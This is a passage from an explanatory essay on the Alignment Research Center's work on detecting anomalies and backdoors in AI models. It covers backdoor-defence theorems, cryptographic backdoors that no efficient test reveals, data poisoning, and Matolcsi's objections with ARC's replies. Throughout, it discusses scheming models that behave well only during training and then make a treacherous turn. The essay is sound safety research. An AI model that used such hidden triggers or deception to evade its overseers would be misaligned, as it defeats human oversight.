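Suppose M and m disagree on 3% of inputs, nearly always because m is less capable. A detector based on disagreement would block M's answer in all of these cases, which are where M is most useful. A detector that could recognize when M was reasoning in its usual way would let most of these answers through. Such a detector would therefore be worth having, but it again requires a workable account of a model's reasons.

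Using m alone is also safe only if m hasn't copied M's bad behaviour. If developers train m on ordinary inputs, where M behaves well, m may not learn behaviour that M shows only in rare circumstances. But if M behaves well because it expects to gain by it, nobody knows whether m would learn the good behaviour or the motive.

### The slow scoring function in ARC's current plan

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has mostly treated a reliable T or C as a convenient assumption that it hopes to drop later. Its recent plans still rely on a similar assumption. Its 2026 overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes a process that monitors a model's training and records the structure that the model acquires. The developers would use this structure to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure without waiting to observe one, then train the model to make that estimate small.

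According to the overview, the plan needs roughly these ingredients:

1. Estimators that predict a model's behaviour from a description of its computation, such as its weights, without relying on samples of its outputs.
2. Tools that identify structure as training adds it to the weights, and convert it into advice for the estimators.
3. A way to deal with real-world inputs, such as the questions that people send to a chatbot, which nobody can describe with an exact formula.
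4. A mathematically well-defined function, "even a slow and impractical one", that scores the model's outputs, or perhaps states of the world, by how good they are.
5. Optionally, mechanistic anomaly detection, to determine whether outputs look good for the right reasons.

A slow T that judges actions would have the mathematical form that the scoring function needs. Once its weights and any random choices are fixed, it assigns a definite score to every action, even if computing that score takes a week. But the score may not be a good one. The overview calls this problem the most neglected part of ARC's research, and notes that no concise set of rules has ever captured morality well. It favours an AI that follows the user's current preferences and defers to the user's future self on hard questions.

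That approach is open to its own version of sensor tampering, since an AI could influence the user to judge the world favourably without improving it. The overview describes distinguishing such influence from actual improvement as a real technical problem. A scoring function that could do this might well make a detector of unusual reasons unnecessary, but if the function can be fooled, developers need another way to tell whether a high score is deserved, and it is hard to do that without mechanistic anomaly detection.

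Christiano still expects explanations to help with this eventually. In *Returning to ARC*, he writes that they should let developers define training objectives in terms of what causes a regularity, not just the regularity itself. But ARC hasn't spent much time on the idea recently, because he thinks the main bottleneck will probably be finding explanations at all.

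## What can be proved about detecting departures from a reference function

Defining an anomaly as a disagreement with a reference function makes it precise enough to prove theorems about whether a detector exists and how long it has to run, without first settling what an explanation is. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied these questions for backdoors in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on inputs with a secret trigger, such as the checkerboard that makes an image classifier answer "airplane".

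The reference is a function f, the model before anyone altered it. The altered model is f*, and an input x is anomalous if f*(x) ≠ f(x). The defender receives f* but never f, and has to recognise an anomalous input when it arrives. This is harder than safe distillation in one respect, because there the trusted model T is available, though slow.

### The order of moves

The functions take a string of n bits and output 0 or 1. Both f and f* must belong to a class F that the two players know, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. The game has four steps:

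1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f.
2. A random draw from D determines the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker chooses the backdoored function f*. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs from D.
4. A coin toss determines whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f* with the trigger. The defender should accept the first pair and reject the second.

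This ε limits how often the two functions may differ and is unrelated to the ε in ARC's decision rule. The defender can read the function's full description and sample random inputs from D with the function's outputs. The class F is "ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ" if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. Guessing wins half the time, so the definition is useful only for confidence above 50%.

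Christiano and colleagues give the defender a specific input because examining the model alone can be hopeless. Cryptographers had already built backdoors in 2022 that no efficient test of the model could reveal. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that for some deep networks even a defender with unlimited computation can barely tell a tampered model from a clean one. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers triggers made of a small patch of fixed pixels. It proves that deciding whether a network has such a trigger is at least as hard as a difficult problem in logic: deciding whether some of a formula's variables can be set so that no choice of the others makes it true.

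### Why the trigger has to be random

Suppose each function in F represents a lock with a million possible codes. The function outputs 1 for the one code that opens the lock and 0 for every other code, and all codes are equally likely under D.

The attacker chooses the lock that opens with 417,203 as f, and the random draw then makes 088,516 the trigger. Since f outputs 0 on the trigger, f* has to output 1, so it must be the lock that opens with 088,516. The defender can reject whenever the drawn code opens the lock. This fails only if the random draw hits the code of f itself, which has a one-in-a-million chance.

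If the attacker sees the trigger before choosing f, they can take the lock that opens with 088,516 as f and a lock with some other random code as f*. This in effect removes a backdoor from f instead of adding one. Either way, the defender receives a lock with a random code and an input that almost certainly doesn't open it, so they can only guess which case they are in.

The defender would also fail if the attacker could choose the trigger freely. The attacker could find two functions that agree almost everywhere, pick an input where they disagree, and call either one the original. The defender could not tell from the functions which came first. Drawing the trigger at random, after the attacker has committed to f but before they choose f*, removes this symmetry.

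### What unlimited computation can achieve

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends almost entirely on ε and on how flexible the class F is. The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of outputs.

For example, one class contains the functions that output 1 for every number above some cutoff and 0 otherwise. For the number 5, a cutoff of 4 gives 1 and a cutoff of 6 gives 0, so both outputs are possible. But no cutoff gives 1 for the smaller of two numbers and 0 for the larger, so the VC dimension of this class is 1. If the functions instead output 1 inside some interval, all four combinations of outputs are possible for two numbers. With three numbers, no interval can contain the outer two and leave out the middle one,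 so the VC dimension is 2. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*.

Writing d for the VC dimension, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". More exactly, some method wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and no method can guarantee more than 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, as long as these figures are above one half. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, the best confidence lies between 98.5% and 99.95%. If ε is one in a thousand, no method can guarantee much more than 50%.

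When ε is large, the attacker wins by hiding the change among random outputs. They can spread the inputs over about d points on which the class allows every combination of outputs, and choose f's output at each point by a coin toss. To make f*, they flip the output at the trigger. The outputs of f* look as random as those of f, so the defender has no basis for telling which function they were given.

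When ε is small compared with 1/d, the defender can win by voting. They receive a function f′, which may be f or f*, and an input x′. They then do the following:

1. Draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs from D and record what f′ outputs on each.
2. Use a learning algorithm to predict the output on x′ from these examples alone.
3. Repeat both steps many times with fresh random inputs.
4. Reject if more than half of the predictions differ from f′(x′), and accept otherwise.

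The predictions are guesses about f, even if the defender has received f*. The two functions differ so rarely that a sample of this size has at least a 4 in 5 chance of containing no input where they disagree. In that case, the learning algorithm receives only outputs that f would also have given, so it usually predicts f(x*), and the vote exposes f*.

A larger sample would make the predictions more accurate but would be more likely to include inputs that the attacker has changed. In the example with d = 1,000 and ε = one in a million, each sample contains 200,000 inputs, and the learning algorithm in the proof has an error rate of at most 0.5%. About 1,400 rounds are enough to bring the chance that contaminated samples spoil a quarter of the votes below one in a thousand.

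The Alignment Research Center calls this "distillation plus ensembling". The method doesn't use any information about how f′ computes its answer. Another method in the paper needs no relearning. The defender picks a random function from the neighbourhood of f′, favouring functions that agree with f′ on most inputs, and rejects if the two differ on x′. This gives nearly the same guarantee, and Christiano and colleagues think it may take less computation to approximate for real models.

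### When the defender has limited time

The learning algorithm behind the theorem takes exponential time, so it is impractical for large problems. Christiano and colleagues therefore also study efficient defenders, whose running time is polynomial in n and 1/δ. They call a class efficiently defendable if such a defender can reach any desired confidence once ε is small enough.

A class of functions is efficiently learnable, or "PAC learnable" (probably approximately correct), if an efficient algorithm can, with high probability, closely approximate any function in the class from random examples, whatever distribution they are drawn from. Every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable, because the defender can run the same vote with the efficient algorithm instead of the slow one.

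The converse is false, because a defender can win even when no efficient algorithm can learn the functions. One example is a collection of 2ⁿ functions whose outputs are all random. No efficient algorithm can learn them, because most random functions differ on about half of all inputs from every function that such an algorithm could output. Any two functions in the collection also differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker cannot find an f* that is close to f, and a defender who always accepts will win.

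That example is somewhat trivial, because there is nothing to detect. Christiano and colleagues fix this by allowing each function to have one exceptional input with its own stored output. The attacker can now insert a backdoor, but the defender can read the function's description and check whether x′ is the exception. The proof assumes that every program can consult a shared source of random answers. They conjecture that an ordinary class of functions would also work, under a standard cryptographic assumption.

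### Decision trees

Decision trees are a more natural class in which defence is easier than learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input, the result determines which bit it checks next, and so on until it reaches a leaf, which contains the output. The defender follows the path that x′ takes through the tree, counts the different bits checked along it, and rejects if there are too many.

Suppose that all inputs are equally likely, the tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the defender wants 99% confidence. A leaf that the tree reaches after checking 17 bits receives one in 2¹⁷ (about 131,000) inputs. There are at most 1,000 leaves at that depth or deeper, so together they receive less than 1% of inputs. If the defender rejects whenever the tree checks 17 bits or more, it will therefore reject an unaltered tree less than 1% of the time.

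The attacker can't easily keep the path short. If f checks 16 bits of the trigger and f* checks 10, every input that matches the trigger on those 26 bits reaches the same leaf as the trigger in each tree, so the trees disagree on it. At least one in 67 million inputs match, which is far more disagreement than an ε below one in ten billion allows. Since the trigger is random, f will probably check no more than 16 bits of it. In that case f* has to check at least 18, and the defender rejects.

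This method takes as long as running the tree once, while a learning algorithm would need the outputs for many inputs. Christiano and colleagues call it a mechanistic defence because it uses how the function computes its output. They prove it works when all inputs are equally likely, and they suspect similar methods would work for some other classes of functions, perhaps even with other distributions of inputs.

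It resembles the detectors that look for rare activations, and rarity is the right test here, but for a reason specific to trees. An example by Thomas Read shows how the same idea can fail for logical formulas. His original formula outputs 1 when the last two bits are both 1. The backdoored formula also outputs 1 on one other input, where every bit except the last is 1. When the backdoored formula is written in the obvious way, one part of it is almost never active, which reveals the backdoor. But Read found an equivalent formula in which every gate receives every combination of inputs at least one time in eight. A detector that looks for rare patterns at individual gates would miss the backdoor, although it might succeed if it could first rewrite the formula.

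### Circuits that hide the trigger

A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates, and circuits can express essentially anything that neural networks can. Christiano and colleagues prove that polynomial-size circuits, whose number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of n, are not efficiently defendable. An attacker can change the output on a single input so that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing.

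The proof makes two cryptographic assumptions. The first is that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The attacker uses them to build a pseudorandom function, which turns each input into a bit that looks random to anyone without a secret key. The key can be "punctured" at one input, so that it still works for every other input but gives no usable information about the bit at that one. The second assumption is that there is an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator, a program that rewrites circuits so that no efficient test can tell which of two identically behaving circuits it started from.

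The attacker obfuscates the pseudorandom function and uses the obfuscated version as f. To make f*, they puncture the key at the trigger, store the opposite of the correct bit for that input, and obfuscate the result.

No efficient defender can distinguish f from f*. The proof compares both with a third circuit that uses the punctured key but stores the correct bit. This circuit behaves exactly as f does, so the obfuscator makes the two indistinguishable. It differs from f* only in the stored bit, and someone who has only the punctured key cannot tell whether that bit is correct, so the third circuit is also indistinguishable from f*.

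With unlimited computation, the same backdoor would be easy to catch. Circuits that can be described in a million bits have a VC dimension of at most a million. If the inputs are 200 bits long and f* differs from f on only one of them, ε is 1/2²⁰⁰, and the voting method fails with a probability below 10⁻⁵⁰. So the definition of an anomaly is exact, and a detector that is almost never wrong exists in principle, but nobody can run one in a reasonable time. Agreeing on a reference therefore would not guarantee a usable detector.

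The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't establish that ordinary neural networks are this hard to defend. The attacker deliberately builds the circuit out of cryptography, and Bogdanov and colleagues point out that obfuscators of this kind remain far from practical. For more restricted circuits, whose depth grows only with the logarithm of n, nobody knows whether efficient defence is possible. Under a standard assumption these circuits can't be learned efficiently, so they could be a natural example of a class that can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently.

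### How the backdoor gets in

The attacker in this game writes f* directly. An attacker who can only tamper with the training data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who influence the model only through the labels on its training examples. If the model learns a rule for recognising triggers from those labels, a defender with as many labelled examples of triggers and ordinary inputs can recover the rule by running the same training procedure. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way either.

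In tests on four language models, Kaneko found that attackers and defenders both succeeded on an easy secret rule and both failed on a hard one. This result rules out hiding a cryptographic backdoor through labels alone, which makes the circuit theorem less worrying for people concerned only with poisoned data. But it assumes that the defender already has many labelled triggers, whereas a detector for treacherous turns may have to recognise the first one it encounters. It also concerns recovering the whole rule rather than judging a single input.

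Other theorems apply to defenders with different options. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that an efficient filter outside a language model can fail to recognise malicious prompts when their author shares a secret with the model. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025) shows that a defender can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without detecting it, by computing a fresh answer that is accurate on average. This works efficiently when the correct answers are close to a linear function of the input, a much simpler case than that of a large language model.

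### A model that nobody altered

ARC studied backdoors because a model that will later make a treacherous turn resembles a backdoored function. In the analogy, f is a cooperative model, f* is one that behaves cooperatively only during training, and the trigger is an input that f* classifies as coming from after training. The training process takes the role of the attacker, since no person inserts this backdoor.

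The voting method would succeed in the game if ε were small compared with 1/d, and the Alignment Research Center considers that a reasonable assumption. Suppose developers train a network with a billion parameters on about a billion examples. If the network misbehaved on one input in a million, it would do so about a thousand times during training, and training would probably correct it.

But that method relies on a random trigger, whereas a scheming model's trigger depends on the model's own reasoning about whether it is still in training. The vote also requires the defender to train new models on the suspect model's outputs, and a similar training process produced the scheming. If the new models learn to scheme too, they may all give the same bad answer on the trigger, and the vote would not correct it. The Alignment Research Center concludes that the method probably exploits a flaw in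 the analogy. It has similar doubts about other methods that replace the given function with a more "normal" one, because scheming might be among the simpler and more general strategies that such methods favour.

A mechanistic defence might carry over better. If it could identify the part of the computation that determines that training is over, it wouldn't matter whether the trigger was random. But there are few examples of such defences so far, and decision trees are very different from neural networks.

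The impossibility result is also an imperfect guide to trained models. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce an obfuscated pseudorandom function, although trained networks are already hard to interpret without one. Developers can also record the whole training process, which gives them information that the defender in the game lacks. In the circuit construction, a defender with the original secret key could compute the correct bit for any input and would catch the attacker immediately. A record of training might similarly reveal information that is hard to extract from the finished weights.

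The Alignment Research Center suggests several versions of the game that are closer to this situation. One would require f to be learned from a dataset, and another would limit the attacker's computing power. A third would let the attacker choose the trigger, provided it met some formal condition that took a lot of computation to check. The version closest to watching a model train would give the defender a full record of the attacker's computation.

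## Why a reference model does not remove the need for examples

A reference model T settles which inputs are anomalous, but a detector for safe distillation has no time to run it. In 2025 David Matolcsi argued that T therefore leaves the builder with the original problem, which is to detect anomalies from examples. ARC recommended his posts to readers who wanted to understand the objections to its plans, and its researchers answered him in 2025 and again in 2026. His argument has six steps:

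1. The detector must run in about the time that U takes, so it can't run T on the input it is judging.
2. It must therefore work out T's answer from what U computes.
3. To do that reliably, it needs an explanation of why U and T usually agree, which links parts of U's computation to parts of T's.
4. There are no such links in general, because two programs can reach the same answers by unrelated routes.
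5. If the models use tools or remembered facts, their agreement also depends on empirical regularities, which are facts learned from data that nobody can derive from the computation alone.
6. So the builder can only compare U's activations on a new input with its activations on examples where the two models agreed.

Matolcsi offers this as a reason for pessimism and doesn't claim to have proved it. He also says he never understood what ARC would do with T after using it to define an anomaly.

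### Running T in advance

Step 1 is true by definition, but the time limit applies only when a new input arrives. Developers could run T for months beforehand, record where U disagrees with it, and train a classifier on the results. That would seem to turn anomaly detection back into ordinary supervised learning.

Suppose T labels a million inputs this way. If U deliberately disagrees with T only when it detects a sign that testing is over, and none of the inputs contains that sign, the data will have no examples of deliberate disagreement for a classifier to learn from. Any disagreements would be mistakes by U, so the classifier would learn to recognise questions that U tends to get wrong.

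Developers could try to provoke the bad behaviour. Hilton considers this for a model that misbehaves once it believes the year is 2032. They could change the dates on newspaper articles, but an intelligent model might notice that other details didn't fit and realise it was being tested. If a model misbehaves only on inputs that a cryptographic one-way function turns into a long string of zeros, developers may never find such an input.

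A better use of T's labels would be to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts T's answer from U's activations. T answers yes to some questions and no to others, so the probe gets examples of both. For each new input, the detector compares the probe's prediction with U's answer.

U and T gave the same answer on every labelled input, so the labels fit two kinds of probe equally well: one that reads what U believes and one that reads what U is about to output. The output probe would never raise an alarm. This resembles the problem of the two reporters for the vault. Because T can label cases that fool people, its labels would rule out a probe that answers as a human observer would, but not one that copies U's answer. That probe differs from one that reads U's beliefs only when U lies.

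T can still improve the trusted examples by checking them for tampering that people missed and by confirming that difficult cases can be trusted, so the examples no longer have to be easy. If somebody thinks of simulating a new kind of drilling machine, T can confirm that a defence against it is honest. But these are all examples of U behaving well, and the detector still has to determine how far a new case may differ from them.

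### Chess without a common method

Step 2 holds for a perfect detector. On a yes-or-no question, if U answers yes and the detector correctly flags a disagreement, T's answer must be no. An imperfect detector could use less information, such as a sign that U is departing from its usual behaviour. Counting bits works this way for decision trees, but nobody has proved that a comparable test works for large neural networks.

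Matolcsi's example for step 4 is chess. Let T be the minimax algorithm, which follows every possible line of play to the end of the game and chooses the move with the best guaranteed result. Let U be a neural network that plays very well after a fraction of a second. T's answer is well defined, but nobody could run T on an ordinary position, because if each position has about 30 legal moves, there are about 6 × 10¹⁴ lines of play in just the next five moves by each side.

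T and U often choose the same move. But T only records whether each position is won, drawn or lost, while U's activations might represent how exposed a king is. No part of T computes king safety, so matching parts of U to parts of T can't explain the agreement. U's activations may not represent T's move either, since a network can play very well without working out the perfect move.

Matolcsi thinks more realistic cases are similarly hopeless. U may answer after one pass through its layers, while T writes out a long chain of thought. To multiply 47 by 36, T might write down 1,410 and 282 and add them to get 1,692. U might estimate that the product lies between 1,688 and 1,697 and work out separately that it ends in 2. The answers match because both methods are sound, but neither 1,410 nor 282 appears in U's computation.

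The chess case is convincing evidence that matching parts will not work in general. It's weaker evidence about models with a shared history, because a model trained on T's answers may also learn some of the intermediate results that T uses. Step 3 is also questionable, since an explanation may not have to match parts at all.

ARC argued in 2026 that a detector could tell when a chess network isn't trying, without having a concept of "trying" or access to the perfect move. The detector would use an explanation of how the network's computation leads to wins under the rules of chess to estimate how likely the network is to win a particular game. The estimate should be lower in games where the network isn't trying, because the explanation must include the steps by which trying makes a win more likely.

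That would be a good reply to the chess example if anyone could do it. ARC suggests starting with the simpler problem of estimating White's chance of winning from a given position when both sides play at random, more accurately than by playing out games. The next step would be to explain why a network's evaluation of a position correlates with the result. ARC regards this as perhaps halfway to explaining a language model.

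### Facts that come from outside

Step 5 is easiest to see with an ordinary question, such as when a museum opens. T looks up the hours on the web, and U answers from its training data. Their answers match because the museum hasn't changed its hours since that data was collected, and nobody could deduce that from the weights of either model.

Matolcsi illustrates empirical regularities with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that continues "Barack" with "Obama". A full explanation of this would have to include the 2008 election, the economic and political conditions behind it, and so on back to the Big Bang. None of that history is in the network, so an explanation of GPT-2 has to accept as given that "Obama" usually followed "Barack" in the training text.

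If an explanation can include some facts without giving reasons for them, it could include too many. For example, "the model behaves well when asked to" also describes a pattern that held throughout training. If the explanation includes this pattern as just another empirical regularity, it won't cover why the model behaves well, and a detector that uses it could not distinguish an honest model from one that behaves well only until it has an opportunity to misbehave.

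In the plan that Matolcsi knew, a search procedure would build the explanation piece by piece, using some percentage of the compute used in training. A scoring rule would determine which pieces were most worth explaining, which Matolcsi calls capacity allocation. In his example of how this could go wrong, a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. If the rule rewards deeper explanations, the search may use up its compute rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never uses. If it doesn't, the search may never break "the model behaves well" down into "the model wants power" and "behaving well in tests helps it to get power".

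ARC's guideline was that an explanation only has to include as much as the model knows. Matolcsi doubts that this can be made precise. One of ARC's test cases was a small network that finds the position of the second-largest number in a list, and it makes little sense to ask what such a network understands.

A trusted model was supposed to help with this choice. ARC considered joining U to a slow catastrophe detector, C, and explaining why the combined system almost never outputs 1. Working backwards from C's output would show which parts of U's computation needed explaining. Matolcsi says nobody had a plan for doing this. He also suspects the approach is circular, because tracing the signal back through C amounts to explaining why U and T usually agree, and that explanation also depends on empirical regularities.

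One defender of ARC's approach replied that the same objection would seem to rule out machine learning. Gradient descent, the usual training method, somehow memorises that "Obama" follows "Barack" but compresses many facts about falling fruit into something more general, and nobody tells it which to do. A search for explanations could perhaps make the same choices by a similar process. A deceptive model works out deception, so a search that ran parallel to training wouldn't treat it as a brute fact.

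Matolcsi was not persuaded, because gradient descent has to find whatever makes the model perform well, and explaining scheming may not improve performance. The search would have to reliably produce an explanation of the scheming but not of countless other facts that matter just as little to the model's score, and he didn't see what would make it do so. This seems right as an objection to the 2025 plan, which relied on a scoring rule that nobody had written down.

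### The 2025 concession

A researcher at ARC first replied that the best case for ARC's work did not depend on the plans Matolcsi criticised. They said a formal theory of explanation that worked on neural networks would probably be useful for something, and that anomaly detection was partly a test case for it. They also listed false alarms in anomaly detection and "the whole minefield of empirical regularities" among the objections that worried them most.

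Matolcsi answered that ARC would face empirical regularities even with this more modest aim. After discussing it with others, the researcher agreed that he was basically right. No realistic use in alignment could avoid the problem of regularities, if only because developers train any model worth worrying about on real-world data. The researcher still preferred to work out explanations first, since that problem should become more concrete afterwards.

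The one exception they had found was estimating the probability of a formally defined catastrophe on a formally defined distribution of inputs, and they didn't think it very compelling. One could formally define a distribution of ordinary inputs by having a generative network produce them from random numbers. But somebody would then have to explain that network, and because its developers had trained it on real data, the explanation would have to account for the same regularities.

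### Explaining the computation and learning the inputs

A bolder reply followed in 2026. It is apparently by Paul Christiano, since its author mentions being back at ARC and Christiano returned that year as executive director. He acknowledges that in 2025 ARC expected to treat some logical facts as brute regularities, such as the rule of thumb that a queen is worth nine pawns. This was worrying because there was then no clear reason not to treat "the model tells the truth" the same way.

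ARC now proposes to explain everything that is purely computational. For example, the value of a queen follows from the rules of chess and the weights of the two players' networks. ARC should therefore be able to calculate, more accurately than by playing out games, how much losing the queen reduces a network's chance of winning. Empirical regularities remain only where the inputs come from an unknown source, such as the questions people send to a chatbot. By this standard, a Python interpreter is part of the computation ARC should explain, while the contents of the web are data.

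The Alignment Research Center's overview of its research gives a reason for treating the two differently. No analysis of a model's weights can determine how often people ask for help with homework and how often for advice on relationships, so we have to count those requests. The overview considers counting safe because the facts of nature were not selected to mislead us, whereas training selected the model's weights to look good to us and perhaps to fool us. It makes an exception for data poisoning, and a similar exception seems necessary for users who choose inputs to make a model misbehave.

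The reply also addresses the danger of accepting good behaviour as a brute fact. ARC wants to learn the simplest facts about the inputs from which the model's performance follows. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, and a tiny share of the model's weights represents it. "Model M always behaves well" is about as complicated as M itself, because stating it precisely requires a description of M. A learning method that prefers simple facts would therefore not adopt it as a fact about the world.

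This answers the 2025 worry better than a scoring rule would, because it gives a reason why the two facts differ. Developers must still choose which facts about the environment to model. ARC proposes learning roughly those that the AI itself could have learned by reducing its training loss, but it has done little work on this part and has not tested it. Christiano acknowledges that the new plan looks much more ambitious, since it moves the difficulty into explaining the computation.

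ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* had already named finding explanations as the likely main technical risk, because there was no simple reason to expect it to be feasible. Matolcsi also doubts that every surprising mathematical fact has a short explanation. The case that worries him most is the Hadamard conjecture, which says that for every size divisible by four, there is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians expect the conjecture to be true, but ARC found no simple argument for it. ARC is therefore committed to the view that the conjecture either is false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed.

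### The estimators and the matching sampling principle

ARC wrote its heuristic estimator as G(X|π), where X is a quantity and π is an argument. The 2026 reply replaces this single estimator with a family of estimators G_m(X|π), where m is the amount of computation allowed. The estimate should be good even with an empty π if X comes from a random network, but for a trained network π has to describe the structure that training produced.

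For a network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes a single π of about the same size will help answer typical questions about the network. A very specific question that takes n bits to state may need another n bits of advice. π would be built up during training, so nobody would have to choose in advance which behaviours to explain. The estimator would handle unstructured details by computing for longer, without storing them in π, which is why ARC believes it no longer needs capacity allocation for the model itself.

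ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets a standard for how good these estimates should be. Let M_θ be a network with architecture M and weights θ, possibly with a catastrophe detector attached. Its input has two parts, a context c and a random part x. The usual way to estimate its average output in a given context is to run it on many random values of x. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every architecture has an estimator G_M, and every θ a short explanation π, that meet three conditions for every tolerance ε:

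1. G_M takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network 1/ε² times.
2. Its error is no larger than the error from that many samples: E_c[(G_M(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].
3. G_M is mechanistic.

E_c and E_x are averages over random contexts and random values of x, and Var_x measures how much the output varies with x. "Short" means that π is at most a constant times as long as θ. If ε is 0.01, the estimator gets as much time as about 10,000 runs take, and it must do at least as well as an estimate from 10,000 samples.

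Without the contexts, π could state the network's average output, and G_M could repeat it. With a great many possible contexts, π is too short to list all the answers, so it has to contain more general information about the network.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the principle isn't fully formal either. Roughly, a mechanistic estimator never extrapolates from behaviour it has examined to behaviour it hasn't. Suppose a function takes n bits, a simple argument suggests that its average output is 0, and it outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because it counts those 100 outputs and still uses an average of 0 for the other inputs. If the function does always output 1, ARC expects this to have a short explanation, which π should provide.

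This condition separates ARC's plan from Matolcsi's conclusion. In step 6, the builder generalises from examples of U's behaviour, which a mechanistic estimator is not allowed to do.

A yes-or-no circuit with 100 input bits illustrates why an estimator might match sampling. Suppose the circuit outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, while a simple argument gives an estimate of 50%. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. If only the first ten bits affect the output, π can include that fact, and the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations of those bits to get the exact answer.

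The advantage can be much larger for rare events. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Seeing it happen would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about three million in total.

π is useful only if someone can find it. In a second version of the principle, an explaining algorithm observes training and builds π in about as long as training takes. ARC considers doubling the cost of training well worth it to avoid a catastrophe. The overview adds that observing training may be unavoidable, for the same cryptographic reasons that make obfuscated circuits hard to inspect.

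### Results on random networks

So far, the best support for the principle comes from untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. They chose the weights at random and estimated the average output over inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution.

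Like the procedure Xu described, their method works through the network layer by layer. It describes each layer's activations by their cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure departures from a bell curve. The method tracks cumulants up to some order K. A higher K takes more computation but makes the estimate more accurate in wide networks.

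Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough error, the method is faster than sampling by a factor of n, the number of units in a layer. The proof covers only activation functions that are polynomials, but the experiments used the more common ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. These are the results for networks with 256 units per layer:

| Hidden layers | Best versions of the method compared with sampling |
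|---|---|
| 2 | Better by a factor of about 1,000 |
| 4 | Better by a factor of about 10 to 100 |
| 8 | Worse than sampling once K reaches 4 |

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method does less well on running time, because minor steps that the researchers have not optimised take up most of it. They expect the method to outperform sampling again at eight layers if the network is wide enough, but they don't know whether any method can match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit.

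The results on rare events matter more for safety. In one test, Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that a unit's value exceeds a high threshold, using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. With that many samples, sampling does worse than guessing zero when the probability is below one in 5,695. Their method had a typical error under 30% at probabilities a hundred times lower than that, and it beat every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower.

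ARC has also solved some related problems, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true. It reports substantial progress, but no full solution, for a network with one very wide hidden layer where training adjusts only the last set of weights. In 2026 it started a public contest to improve on its estimates for random MLPs.

Trained networks are much harder to analyse than random ones. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates become less reliable once the weights are no longer random. Hilton describes earlier experiments on trained language models with one to four layers, where the rare event was a particular word being the model's top prediction. The best method based on the model's internals did better than plain sampling, but worse than methods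 that steered the inputs towards the event and then corrected for the steering. ARC said in 2026 that it could not yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks it had set itself as challenges.

### What the examples would still be for

If ARC's plan worked, a reference model would have a use that Matolcsi couldn't find in 2025. T or C would define the quantity X, such as whether a slow investigation of U's action would find something badly wrong. G_m would then estimate X without running the investigation. ARC expects this estimate to jump when a model starts trying to take over, unless the investigation would miss the attempt. The builder would not need examples to define U's normal behaviour, because the estimate would follow from U's weights and π.

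Examples of inputs would still be necessary. The overview describes a case in which the inputs are single numbers from a bell curve with a known spread but an unknown average. Suppose the standard deviation is 1, the true average is 0, and the model fails on any input above 4, or about one input in 32,000. Running the model on 1,000 inputs will probably produce no failures. But the same 1,000 inputs determine the average to within about 0.03, and an explanation of the model would show that it fails above 4. Together these give the failure rate to within about 13%.

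The accuracy comes largely from assuming a bell curve. If one input in 10,000 came from another source and was always above 4, the true failure rate would be about four times the estimate. There would also be a 90% chance that the 1,000 examples included none of these inputs. An incomplete set of examples can therefore leave a danger undetected, even when the explanation of the model is perfect.

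Hilton's model that waits for 2032 raises this difficulty, since no input collected in 2026 comes from that year. He suggests that developers specify a broad distribution of possible inputs, for instance by randomising the president's name and other details in news articles. The distribution only has to include some articles that the model would treat as coming from 2032, and developers do not have to produce one. If the model misbehaves when three units are all active, and each unit checks a different detail, an estimator could detect that this combination is possible without an example of it. Developers would still have to choose the right details to randomise.

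Matolcsi rules out only explanations that match U to T part by part, so his conclusion is too strong as a claim about what is possible. It is a good description of what anyone can build now, since ARC's alternative works on random networks but hardly at all on trained ones. Matolcsi puts the chance that ARC's ambitious plan succeeds at about zero and reports that his colleagues usually said 10–20%. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

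## How a detector is built from trusted examples

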